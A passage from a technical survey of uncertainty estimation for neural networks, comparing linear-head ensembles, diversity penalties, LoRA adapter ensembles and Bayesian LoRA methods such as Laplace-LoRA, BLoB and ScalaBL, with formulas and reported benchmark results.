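For linear heads on frozen features, the mathematics of the loss explains most of the convergence. Write φₙ for the features of training example n, yₙ for its label and W for the weights of one head. Training minimises

L(W) = −∑ₙ log softmax(Wφₙ)[yₙ] + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The first term is convex in W, and the weight-decay penalty is strictly convex, so L has exactly one minimum. Heads that start from different random weights all move towards it, and once they reach it they make identical predictions on every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.

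This also weakens the opening argument. −L is the log posterior up to a constant, so the posterior over a linear head also has only one peak, and the situation with +3 and −3 cannot arise. Different heads may still fit the data about equally well, but they lie in one connected region that a Gaussian can cover reasonably well. Members can occupy separate peaks only if they have nonlinear layers of their own.

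Without weight decay, the heads still disagree somewhat after training. The gradient of the first term is a sum of training features multiplied by prediction errors, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of W that is perpendicular to all the training features. Each head keeps its random starting values there. Stopping before convergence also leaves differences between heads. The amount of disagreement among plain heads therefore depends on training settings that people usually choose for other reasons.

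Training the backbone as well pushes the heads further towards agreement. The shared layers receive the summed gradients of all heads, so they move towards features from which every head can produce the same answer. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, fitted unpenalised heads on handwritten digits with and without training the backbone. The variance between the heads' predicted probabilities was 0.12 × 10⁻³ with a frozen backbone and 0.02 × 10⁻³ with a trained one. However, their other measure of diversity, based on the similarity of the heads' activations, rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.024, so the experiment only partly supports this explanation. Gillis and Spadon attribute collapse in general to shared gradients, but in most of their experiments the backbone is frozen and receives no gradient, so convexity is the better explanation there.

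### Resampled data, random anchors and repulsion

The regression example from the previous section has 99 observations at the features (1,0) and none at (0,1). We can use it to show what various remedies can achieve. The table gives the variance across many linear heads, each trained to convergence from starting weights drawn from the prior.

| How the heads train | Variance at (1,0) | Variance at (0,1) |
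|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 0.01 | 1 |
| Same data, weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Same data, no weight decay | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled data, weight decay | about 0.01 | 0 |
| Noisy outputs, each head pulled towards its own random start | 0.01 | 1 |

Resampling, also called bootstrapping or bagging, gives every head a random selection of the training examples. It reproduces the right uncertainty where there are data and none where there are no data. The last row gets both right. Head k draws a starting point w₀ from the prior and noise e from the noise distribution, and then minimises

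‖Y + e − Fw‖² / (2σ²) + ½(w − w₀)ᵀS₀⁻¹(w − w₀)

The solution is w = Σ(Fᵀ(Y + e)/σ² + S₀⁻¹w₀). Over the random draws, w has mean w̄ and covariance Σ(FᵀF/σ² + S₀⁻¹)Σ = Σ, which is exactly the posterior from the previous section. So for regression, well-designed linear heads are samples from the last-layer Gaussian and add no hypotheses beyond those it already covers. Gillis and Trappenberg list the whole-network version as "anchored ensembles".

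Resampling the training data can considerably reduce the accuracy of whole networks. Lee and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-100 and got 66.5% with different random starts, but only 62.1% with resampled data and a common start. On ImageNet, one resampled ensemble scored 55.0%, below the single network's 58.9%. When they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with fewer examples and no duplicates, they saw similar losses, so the losses come from the missing examples rather than the duplicates. They also note that the loss is usually acceptable for shallow or convex models, because random starts alone give those models too little diversity. Linear heads fit that description, although Lee and colleagues did not test any.

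Another option is to vary the training settings. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) gave ensemble members different amounts of regularization. They reported better results than ordinary deep ensembles, and a more efficient version that beat BatchEnsemble. Changing λ moves the minimum of a linear head, but in the worked example every positive λ sends the second weight to zero, so the heads would still make the same prediction at (0,1).

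Steger and colleagues push the heads apart directly. Each training step moves a head towards a better fit and away from the other heads, with a weaker push the farther apart they are. They measure this distance either between weights or between predictions on a chosen set of images. The table shows their results for ten linear heads on a frozen Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100. The scores are based on disagreement, except for the single network, whose scores are based on the entropy of its prediction.

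| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, textures | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.068 |
| Plain heads | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.036 |
| Repelled weights | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.036 |
| Repelled predictions on training images | 0.458 | 0.515 | 0.064 |
| Repelled predictions on shuffled training images | 0.861 | 0.902 | 0.037 |
| Repelled predictions on Tiny ImageNet | 0.943 | 0.904 | 0.041 |
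| Five separate networks | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.017 |

The gains come from repelling the heads' predictions on outside images (here Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs), which amounts to training the heads to disagree on unlabelled data. Repelling the weights changes nothing. Repelling predictions on the training images makes the heads disagree about familiar inputs, so their disagreement no longer identifies unfamiliar ones. Heads trained without repulsion do better than theory might suggest, and here they beat five separate networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the separate networks are almost three points more accurate and better calibrated.

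The effect of repulsion depends heavily on the choice of outside images. On CIFAR-10, one version that used patch-shuffled training images instead had an AUROC of 0.779 for house numbers, compared with 0.926 for plain heads, although Steger and colleagues suggest that shuffled images work about as well when no outside images are available. They acknowledge that repulsion will not help if the chosen images do not cover the inputs the model receives in use. Even covering those inputs may not be enough. For CIFAR-100 heads, repulsion on Tiny ImageNet gave an AUROC of 0.826 for recognising Tiny ImageNet itself, compared with 0.825 for plain heads. Feature collapse in the backbone would explain the lack of improvement.

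In their most encouraging test, they trained on a mixture of clear digits and artificial digits that belong to several classes, then tested whether the uncertainty score could separate ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images. The entropy of a single network scored an AUROC of 0.761, five separate networks 0.939, plain heads 0.962, and heads pushed to disagree on images of letters 0.995. Disagreement between heads adds information here that a single rescaled probability lacks. A method that measures the density of training features, without an ensemble, scored 0.9996.

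### Orthogonal weights and a covariance penalty

Gillis and Spadon compared two penalties that need no outside images. One penalises the squared cosine between every pair of heads' weight vectors to make them orthogonal. Heads with orthogonal weights can still give identical predictions. If two features always take the same value, one head can use only the first and another only the second, and their outputs will match until the features differ on some input.

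The covariance penalty acts on what the heads compute. Each of K heads first turns the features into a small embedding zₖ of D numbers, and a further layer turns the embedding into logits. Stack the centred embeddings of N examples into a matrix Z with KD columns. The penalty is

Ω = (1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

and training adds it to the cross-entropy with weight 0.5. It is zero when every embedding coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated, within a head or between heads. Uncorrelated embeddings can still lead to the same label, so the heads are free to agree on the answer.

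To compare their method with a deep ensemble, Gillis and Spadon split CIFAR-10 by class. They trained a small convolutional network on five classes, used the other five as unfamiliar but similar images, and used photographs of house numbers as very different ones. Each ensemble had ten members, and the results are means over ten random seeds. They measured variance between members' predicted probabilities on familiar images.

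| Method | Variance (× 10⁻³) | ECE | AUROC, held-out classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The covariance penalty raises the variance more than a hundredfold, to about 42% of the deep ensemble's, and closes 45% of the gap in ECE between the orthogonal heads and the ensemble. Gillis and Spadon conclude that it recovers much of an ensemble's diversity and calibration with a single backbone. However, the variance differs widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the comparison does not include a temperature-scaled network. Detection of both kinds of unfamiliar image also got worse, falling below the single network's.

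Detection improved on stronger frozen backbones. Gillis and Spadon trained 32 heads on each of two networks that classify all ten CIFAR-10 classes. As a control, they trained heads with the same two layers but no penalty, to check that the extra layer was not responsible for the improvement. "Near" is the AUROC for images that resemble the training set, and "far" is the AUROC for very different images.

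| Heads | ResNet-18: near | far | ECE | Wide ResNet-28-10: near | far | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no penalty | 0.725 | 0.758 | 0.047 | 0.870 | 0.899 | 0.032 |
| Orthogonal weights | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.044 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.029 |
| Covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.034 |

The control fell well short on ResNet-18 and moderately short on far images with the Wide ResNet, so the penalty caused the improvement. Gillis and Spadon say restored diversity helps detection only when the features are good. This fits the results, but they did not train a deep ensemble of either strong network. Their evidence that penalised heads approach an ensemble therefore comes from the small networks, where detection did not improve.

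### Whether a penalty can express ignorance

Members of a deep ensemble disagree because the data don't determine a single answer and different training runs reach different ones, whereas penalised heads disagree because the loss rewards them for being different. The covariance penalty rewards this difference on the training images, where the model has the most evidence. A developer can therefore increase disagreement by raising the penalty's weight, without learning anything new about what the data leave undetermined. The same doubt applies to language models trained with a reward for diversity.

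The digit experiments support this objection. On five classes of handwritten digits, where accuracy is 99.8%, the penalised heads had a variance of 0.90 × 10⁻³, twice the deep ensemble's 0.44 × 10⁻³. On the harder CIFAR-10 task, they had less than half the ensemble's variance. Compared with separate training runs, the same penalty therefore overstated disagreement on the easy task and understated it on the hard one. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 4 on ResNet-18 made the heads more diverse still, but it lowered the AUROC to 0.765 for near images and 0.833 for far ones, and raised the ECE to 0.206.

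Gillis and Spadon's detection results are evidence that the disagreement between heads is not arbitrary. Arbitrary disagreement would be no larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but on the strong backbones it is clearly larger, and more reliably so than without the penalty. This supports using disagreement to rank images. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show that the amount of disagreement is right, which also matters to a user who averages the heads' probabilities.

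Even the ranking adds little to what a single network already provides. On the same ResNet-18, the ordinary network's highest class probability scores 0.859 on near images and 0.909 on far ones, nearly the same as the penalised heads' 0.858 and 0.912. Measuring the distance to the nearest training features scores higher, at 0.887 and 0.934. Gillis and Spadon acknowledge that this method performs best, but point out that it has to store and search the features of the whole training set.

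Their one test on text used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with heads that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Here orthogonal weights raised the AUROC for documents with shuffled words from 0.825 with plain heads to 0.881. The covariance penalty gave no further gain on those documents, and on posts from unfamiliar topics it scored 0.752, below the 0.773 for orthogonal weights.

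## Ensembles of low-rank adapters and distributions over one adapter

The heads in the previous section could only use the features the frozen backbone supplied. LoRA adapters, the low-rank products BA that fine-tuning adds to frozen weight matrices, sit inside the backbone, often in every layer, so they can change those features. If the pretrained network maps two inputs to nearly the same features, changing an early layer may make their features more distinct. Nonlinear layers follow each adapter, so the loss is no longer convex, and separate training runs can end with different adapter weights.

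Another argument for adapters is based on the amount of data. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* argues that the case for Bayesian methods is clearer in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, while fine-tuned ones tend to be overconfident, and the fine-tuning dataset is often much smaller than the pretraining corpus. If uncertainty is greatest where data are scarce, the weights learned in fine-tuning are the ones to treat as random. One can do this by training several adapters or by putting a distribution over the weights of one.

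### How members on one backbone come to differ

In an ensemble of M adapters, member m computes in each adapted layer

hₘ = W₀x + BₘAₘx

and the user averages the M output probabilities. The members have only frozen weights in common, so a developer can train them one after another, on separate machines, or all together. At prediction time the backbone stays in memory and the program swaps the small matrices in and out. Wang and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to load a 13-billion-weight model onto the processor and 0.1 seconds to load an adapter.

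All members start out as the same function, because B starts at zero. What separates them first is the random A. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on a training input x. The gradient for A is Bᵀgxᵀ, which is zero at the start, and the gradient for B is g(Ax)ᵀ. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the layer's weights by

ΔW = −η g xᵀAᵀA

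and changes its output on another input x′ by −η g (xᵀAᵀAx′). Full fine-tuning would put xᵀx′ in place of the term in brackets. If A has Gaussian entries, scaled so that AᵀA averages to the identity, the bracketed term has mean xᵀx′ and variance

(‖x‖²‖x′‖² + (xᵀx′)²) / r

Suppose x′ is perpendicular to x and the rank r is 8. Full fine-tuning would leave the layer's output on x′ unchanged. Each adapter instead changes that output by ηg times a different random number, whose standard deviation is 0.35‖x‖‖x′‖. Random starts therefore make members differ on inputs unlike the training example, which is what an ensemble needs. The effect shrinks as the rank grows, and it is small while training has moved the weights only a little.

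The order of the training examples is another source of differences between ensemble members. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers, Wang and colleagues varied only the starting weights, then only the data order. Either change was enough for the ensemble to outperform its members, and data order contributed more. By contrast, studies of networks trained from scratch usually find that random starting weights matter most. Developers can also give each member its own resampled training set, rank, learning rate or choice of adapted matrices.

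### The first ensembles on language models

Wang and colleagues built ensembles of five rank-8 adapters on LLaMA-13b and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles usually had better accuracy and calibration than their members. They were far more accurate than last-layer ensembles on the same backbone, scoring 0.83 against 0.52 on CommonsenseQA and 0.85 against 0.48 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. This supports the claim that adapters can change features in ways a linear head cannot.

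The adapter ensemble's probabilities, however, were worse than uniform guesses on the science and engineering part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Its NLL was 4.04, while giving every option a probability of 0.25 scores 1.39. The training set had only 411 questions, and after 20 passes through it the members were confidently wrong so often that averaging five of them still gave a high NLL. The last-layer ensemble scored 1.72, with lower accuracy. A very large weight decay on B, which pulls each member back towards the pretrained model, stopped the NLL from growing this way, and combining it with an ensemble gave the best results.

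Other kinds of regularization reduced the benefit of averaging. This benefit could disappear when Wang and colleagues stopped training very early or heavily penalised members for departing from the pretrained model's predictions. Both measures keep the members close to their common starting point.

A few months later came a more explicitly Bayesian version on Mistral-7b. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, took as their prior a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. It adds the penalty

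(λ/2) ‖BA‖²

to the loss. Penalising the product has an advantage over penalising A and B separately, because many pairs give the same product: doubling A and halving B changes nothing in the network. On CommonsenseQA, five members overfitted much less as an ensemble than individually. On two parts of MMLU the ensemble made no significant difference, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to training sets so small that the members overfitted before they had learned anything general. That is awkward for the argument from scarce data, since the smallest sets are where an ensemble ought to help most.

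Balabanov and Linander also measured disagreement among the ensemble members by mutual information. After fine-tuning on the science part of MMLU, the members disagreed more about held-out questions from that part than about CommonsenseQA or the social science questions, which they had not been trained on. Disagreement therefore did worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar questions. Balabanov and Linander suggest that the science questions are harder for the model. If so, the disagreement reflected difficulty more than distance from the training data.

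### LoRA-Ensemble and its baseline

The largest claims for adapter ensembles come from image classification. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) trained 16 adapters on a frozen Vision Transformer, an image network built from the same kind of attention layers as a language model. They placed adapters on all four weight matrices of each attention module and reported better accuracy and calibration than an "explicit ensemble" of 16 networks.

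Every member of that explicit ensemble was fine-tuned in full from the same pretrained backbone, so it is not a deep ensemble in the original sense. The comparison is between two ways of fine-tuning one model, and it can't show how 16 separately pretrained models would have performed. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 and HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, HAM10000 | ECE | NLL |
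|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.138 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.569 |
| Explicit ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.536 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.342 |

On CIFAR-100, a single adapter has better NLL and ECE than the explicit ensemble of 16. The LoRA ensemble's NLL is 0.594 lower than the single network's, and the first adapter accounts for 86% of that reduction. Most of the advantage therefore comes from training with LoRA, presumably because it overfits less, and not from averaging. Averaging more adapters even raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.035, because the ensemble became underconfident. Mühlematter and colleagues report that temperature scaling corrected this almost completely.

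Averaging matters more on HAM10000, where 16 adapters are 4.8 percentage points more accurate than one, while the explicit ensemble gains only 1.7 points over its single network. Mühlematter and colleagues split this dataset by image rather than by patient or lesion, so near-duplicates may appear in both the training and test sets. This could inflate every result in the table and may favour some methods more than others.

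They credit their results to greater diversity among members, in both the functions they learn and their weights. But the adapter ensemble appears less diverse than the explicit ensemble if we measure diversity by spread, the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. If the single-network rows in the table represent typical members, the adapter ensemble has a spread of 0.08 on CIFAR-100 and 0.23 on HAM10000, compared with 0.44 and 0.60 for the explicit ensemble. Spread in NLL also rises with overconfidence, because a confident member has a large loss whenever it is wrong. The two findings may therefore be compatible, but a better pooled score doesn't prove that the members are more diverse.

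With 16 members on CIFAR-100, the adapter ensemble had about 14 times fewer parameters than the explicit ensemble, used 9 times less memory at prediction time and ran over 5 times faster on single images, but took about as long to train. On iNaturalist, which has 675,170 photographs of 5,089 species, it nearly matched the explicit ensemble's accuracy and was better calibrated, although it needed adapters of rank 64.

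### Deliberately unlike adapters

If members trained with the same settings end up too similar, a developer can vary the settings. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters per backbone, with ranks of 4, 8, 16, 4 and 8. The adapters also differed in learning rate, adapted matrices, random seed and resampled training set. The idea is that the data do not determine which settings are right, so predictions that change with the settings deserve less trust.

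They also replaced the average with the lowest and highest probabilities that any adapter gave each candidate answer. The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other candidate. Otherwise it returns all the candidates that remain possible under this rule. Suppose there are two options and all five adapters give the first a probability of 0.6. Its lowest probability, 0.6, exceeds the second's highest, 0.4, so the model returns only the first. If the adapters instead give the first option 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is still 0.6, but its lowest probability is 0.05 and the second's highest is 0.95, so the model returns both.

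For comparison, Manchingal and colleagues averaged the same five adapters and scored them by total entropy or by disagreement. The table shows AUROC for Gemma-2-9B on CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, and on TriviaQA with a supporting passage. "Errors" means distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, and "Replaced" means distinguishing prompts with the wrong passage from intact prompts.

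| Score | CoQA: errors | Replaced | TriviaQA: errors | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the base model, no adapters | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.850 | 0.568 |
| Entropy of the averaged adapters | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.683 |
| Disagreement of the adapters | 0.723 | 0.854 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
| Lowest probability of the chosen answer | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.882 |

Disagreement alone is the worst of the four scores at finding errors, and worse than the entropy of a single model without adapters. It does better at detecting a replaced passage. The lowest probability does best or ties for best in every column, but it measures more than disagreement, since it also falls when all the adapters are equally unsure. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, disagreement among the averaged adapters was better than the lowest probability at detecting replaced passages.

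Some of the disagreement was only about capitalisation. On TriviaQA with a passage, one adapter had learned the lower-case format of the reference answers while the others capitalised, so the rule almost never settled on a first token. Manchingal and colleagues solved this by grouping completed answers by meaning before applying the rule. Varying the recipe carries this risk because it can make adapters differ for reasons unrelated to what is true. The baselines did not include five adapters with the same recipe, so we can't tell how much the different recipes contributed to the results.

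### Laplace-LoRA: a Gaussian around one trained adapter

The alternative to training several adapters is to train one and work out how far its weights could move without spoiling the fit. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* applies the Laplace approximation from section 2 to the adapter, a method it calls Laplace-LoRA. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual. Afterwards every entry of A and B becomes random, with a joint Gaussian centred on the trained values θ̂. Its covariance is

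Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where λ is the precision of the prior (one over its variance) and F is the Fisher information, a measure of curvature. To compute F, one draws labels from the model's own predictions and averages the outer products of the gradients of their log probabilities.

An adapter on LLaMA2-7B has about 6 million weights, so F would have about 36 trillion entries. The method therefore ignores correlations between layers and approximates each layer's curvature matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For an A matrix with 4096 inputs and 8 outputs, these are 4096 × 4096 and 8 × 8. The larger one has as many entries as the pretrained weight matrix, and storing it in full would undo LoRA's memory saving, so the method stores only a low-rank approximation of it.

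To predict, the method linearizes the network around the trained adapter:

f(x) ≈ f̂(x) + J(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Here f̂(x) is the trained model's logits and J(x) is their gradient with respect to the adapter weights. As in section 2, the logits are then Gaussian:

f(x) ~ N( f̂(x), J(x)ᵀΣJ(x) )

This is the formula for last-layer regression with J(x) in place of the features φ. An input's variance is large if its logits depend on weights that the fine-tuning data constrained only loosely. The symmetry between A and B is one reason to prefer the linear version to sampling weights directly. The data cannot constrain changes to A and B that leave the product BA unchanged, so the Gaussian is wide in those directions. A large sampled step in such a direction would still change the product, while the linear formula correctly ignores the step.

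The first experiments used no validation data and chose λ by the marginal likelihood on the training set. On the small version of WinoGrande, in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence, standard fine-tuning had an ECE of 31.2% and an NLL of 3.15. An ensemble of three adapters reached 24.7% and 2.46, and Laplace-LoRA reached 2.1% and 0.60. Restricting the Gaussian to the output layer's adapter gave 22.8% and 0.98. Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL than the ensemble on five of the six datasets and matched it on the sixth. Its memory overhead was about 1–5%.

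Much of the apparent benefit of randomness in every layer disappears once a validation set is available. With λ tuned on held-out questions, Laplace over all layers beat the output-layer version by 0.01 to 0.08 in NLL. On WinoGrande, temperature scaling reduced the NLL from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.66. Laplace-LoRA was slightly better than temperature scaling in NLL on all six datasets, and in ECE on five. Its main practical benefit here is that it can correct overconfidence without setting aside any labelled questions, which is useful when there are only a few hundred.

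### Distributions learned during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA accepts the adapter that ordinary fine-tuning produces. The alternative is to train with random weights from the beginning, so that the adapter settles where noise does little harm. Samplawski and colleagues describe several of these methods in the benchmark where they compare them. In Bayesian LoRA by Backprop (BLoB), only A is random. Each of its entries has its own mean and standard deviation, and the layer's weights are

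W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε), with ε ~ N(0, I)

Every training step draws a new ε. Gradient descent then adjusts B, A_μ and A_σ together to maximise the evidence lower bound, the same kind of objective as VBLL's in section 2:

E[log p(D | W₀, B, A)] − KL(q(A) ‖ p(A))

The KL term keeps A_σ from shrinking to zero.

The formula also shows what kind of uncertainty this produces. Row i of A multiplies an input x to give a sum with variance Σⱼ σᵢⱼ²xⱼ², and the rows are independent. If D(x) is the diagonal matrix of these r variances, the layer's output has covariance

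B D(x) Bᵀ

The layer's output is random only in the r directions spanned by the columns of B. With 4096 outputs and rank 8, samples never differ along the remaining 4088 directions, although later layers can spread the differences further. Since D(x) depends only on the squares of the input's components, the layer can't assign different variances to two inputs that differ only in the signs of their components, even if the training data covered one and not the other. The diagonal covariances in section 2 had the same weakness.

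Scalable Bayesian low-rank adaptation (ScalaBL) makes far fewer numbers random. It learns a distribution over a vector s of length r and uses A and B to map samples of this vector into the full weight matrix. With a diagonal map this can be written as

W₀ + B diag(s) A, with s ~ N(s_μ, diag(s_σ²))

For a model with rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers, ScalaBL needs 512 standard deviations, while BLoB needs 2.1 million if each matrix has 4096 inputs. Training again maximises an evidence lower bound. Samplawski and colleagues, some of whom developed ScalaBL, say it uses fewer additional parameters than BLoB while "remaining broadly performant".

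This saving limits the uncertainty that the adapter can express. If aᵢ is row i of A, the variances in D(x) become s_σ,ᵢ²(aᵢᵀx)², so an input perpendicular to all eight rows produces no adapter output and no variance, even if the fine-tuning data included nothing like it. BLoB would still give that input some variance. In a 4096-dimensional space, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any eight given rows, so this form expresses uncertainty mainly about the directions that were useful in fine-tuning.

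Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random but control each through a small matrix. To sample A, the method draws a Gaussian matrix with 9 rows and 9 columns and passes it through a normalizing flow to get U. Two learned projections expand U to the size of A, and a final step adds noise:

A = T_r U T_c + λΣ_A^½ ε

Here λ is a learned noise scale, not the prior precision of Laplace-LoRA. The same steps, with separate parameters, produce B. Fine-tuning fits the projections, the flow and the noise scale, again by maximizing an evidence lower bound. If U has no variance and λ goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to a 4.48-million-parameter adapter and increases training time by about 23%. Predicting with four samples takes 2.8 times as long as one ordinary pass.

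The table gives the NLL that Lin and colleagues report for LLaMA-2-7B. WinoGrande appears in a small and a medium version. ARC has a challenging and an easy set of school science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions.

| Method | WinoGrande, small | ARC, challenge | ARC, easy | WinoGrande, medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.75 | 1.64 | 0.54 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
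| Temperature scaling | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

BLoB beats temperature scaling on every dataset, and by a wide margin on OpenBookQA. Some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which on OpenBookQA is 81.5%, compared with 77.7% for standard fine-tuning. Noise during training therefore seems to act as a useful regularizer, regardless of how well it captures uncertainty. Bayesian-LoRA has the best NLL on four datasets but is worse than temperature scaling on both versions of WinoGrande.

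The small WinoGrande set has only two options per question, so the methods can easily be compared with a constant confidence. Using a method's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would give an NLL between 0.60 and 0.64 at the accuracies these methods reach. Each of the four methods that correct confidence has a worse NLL than this constant would give at its own accuracy. By this score, their question-by-question confidences were no more useful on this dataset than a single well-chosen number.

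The comparison with Bayesian-LoRA has another weakness. Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which shifts a small share of the probability from each correct label to the other labels and so discourages extreme confidence by itself. Their figures for Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling are identical to those *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* published in 2023. The older methods were therefore probably trained without label smoothing, which may explain part of the new method's advantage. Removing the normalizing flow raised the NLL on OpenBookQA from 0.49 to 0.58 and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but barely changed the ECE, so the flow also seems to help mainly by producing better answers.

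The largest gains in NLL were on bigger models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored the probabilities of its written solutions. Temperature scaling had an NLL of 1.96, BLoB 1.21, Laplace-LoRA 0.81 and Bayesian-LoRA 0.51. Accuracy on the final answers stayed between 47% and 51%. On the same task with a 30-billion-weight model, the methods ranked in the same order, but the range was narrower, from 1.02 for temperature scaling to 0.72 for Bayesian-LoRA.

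To test the methods on unfamiliar subjects, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and asked MMLU questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. BLoB did worse than temperature scaling on all four subjects, with an NLL of 1.94 against 1.36 on health. On law, where accuracy was about 37%, every method scored worse than the 1.39 from giving the four answer options equal probability. Bayesian-LoRA came closest, at 1.42, followed by the output-layer version of Laplace-LoRA at 1.49, temperature scaling at 1.65 and Laplace-LoRA over all layers at 1.68. A distribution over the adapter should make predictions less confident on questions this far from its training data, but in these tests it did not lower confidence enough.

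### One noise scale found by search

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) needs neither curvature nor new training. It adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter, equal in size in every direction of a low-rank subspace, so the only unknown is the noise scale σ. According to Samplawski and colleagues, a binary search finds the largest σ that keeps performance on an "anchor" dataset within a tolerance ε of the original. Each step tests the middle of a range and keeps the upper half if the loss of performance is acceptable or the lower half if it isn't, so ten steps narrow the range about a thousandfold.

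Looking for the largest tolerable noise resembles maximizing the evidence lower bound. As long as σ is below the width of the prior, increasing it brings the Gaussian closer to the prior and lowers the KL term, while the tolerance replaces the term that rewards fit. However, the amount of noise depends on ε and on how well the network withstands disturbance, and only indirectly on the number of training examples.

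A single scale also can't give more variance to directions the data leave undetermined. In the worked example from section 2, with 99 observations at (1,0) and none at (0,1), the exact variances are 0.01 and 1. If the anchor data also lie at (1,0), they limit the noise only in that direction. Because the noise is equal in all directions, the unobserved direction then gets the same small variance. A real adapter's subspace has many more dimensions, and the network after it is nonlinear, so inputs can still receive different amounts of uncertainty. Those differences come from how sensitive the network is to noise, not from how many examples supported each direction.

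### The constant in every formula

The table shows what each method makes random and omits fixed scaling factors. For Laplace-LoRA, δ_A and δ_B are Gaussian deviations from the trained values, and their effect is approximated to first order.

| Method | Weights for one sample | Random part | When the distribution is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | W₀ + BₘAₘ | Choice of member m | During M fine-tuning runs |
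| Laplace-LoRA | W₀ + (B + δ_B)(A + δ_A) | All adapter weights | After fine-tuning |
| BLoB | W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε) | A | During fine-tuning |
| ScalaBL | W₀ + B diag(s) A | r numbers per matrix | During fine-tuning |
| TFB | W₀ + BA + noise of scale σ | A low-rank subspace | After fine-tuning, by search |
| Bayesian-LoRA | W₀ + BA, with A and B from U | Both factors | During fine-tuning |

W₀ has no distribution in any row. All six methods therefore approximate the partial integral from section 1, where only the adapter is random, and their posterior is conditional on one outcome of pretraining. Fitting a better distribution over the adapter, or drawing more samples from it, does not account for other values W₀ might have had.

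With plenty of fine-tuning data, the adapter distribution becomes narrow and disagreement fades, even on inputs where a different pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same data, would have given another answer. With very little data, some of the methods also underestimate uncertainty. An untrained adapter has B = 0, so every ensemble member equals the pretrained model and they all agree. BLoB gives the same result because B D(x) Bᵀ is zero. Laplace-LoRA avoids this problem because its covariance without data is that of the prior, and the logits still vary through the gradient with respect to B. In ensembles and BLoB, disagreement has to grow during training before more data can reduce it. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that very early stopping can remove the benefit of an ensemble.

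The usual decomposition of uncertainty can also count gaps in the backbone's knowledge as noise in the data. Balabanov and Linander found that many of the science questions their CommonsenseQA ensemble got wrong had high total entropy but low mutual information, meaning that its members made similarly uncertain predictions. The decomposition treats this shared uncertainty as noise, although learning more science in pretraining could remove it.

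Adapters can also agree because they share a backbone. Manchingal and colleagues gave harmful requests to five Gemma adapters trained on questions about passages. The adapters agreed on a refusal for 97% of these requests, whereas they agreed on a single response for 38% of harmless instructions. The researchers attribute the agreement on refusals to the backbone's earlier safety training. That agreement was desirable, but they acknowledge that all the adapters can also share an error from the pretrained model.

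## Epinets: a small added network trained to express uncertainty

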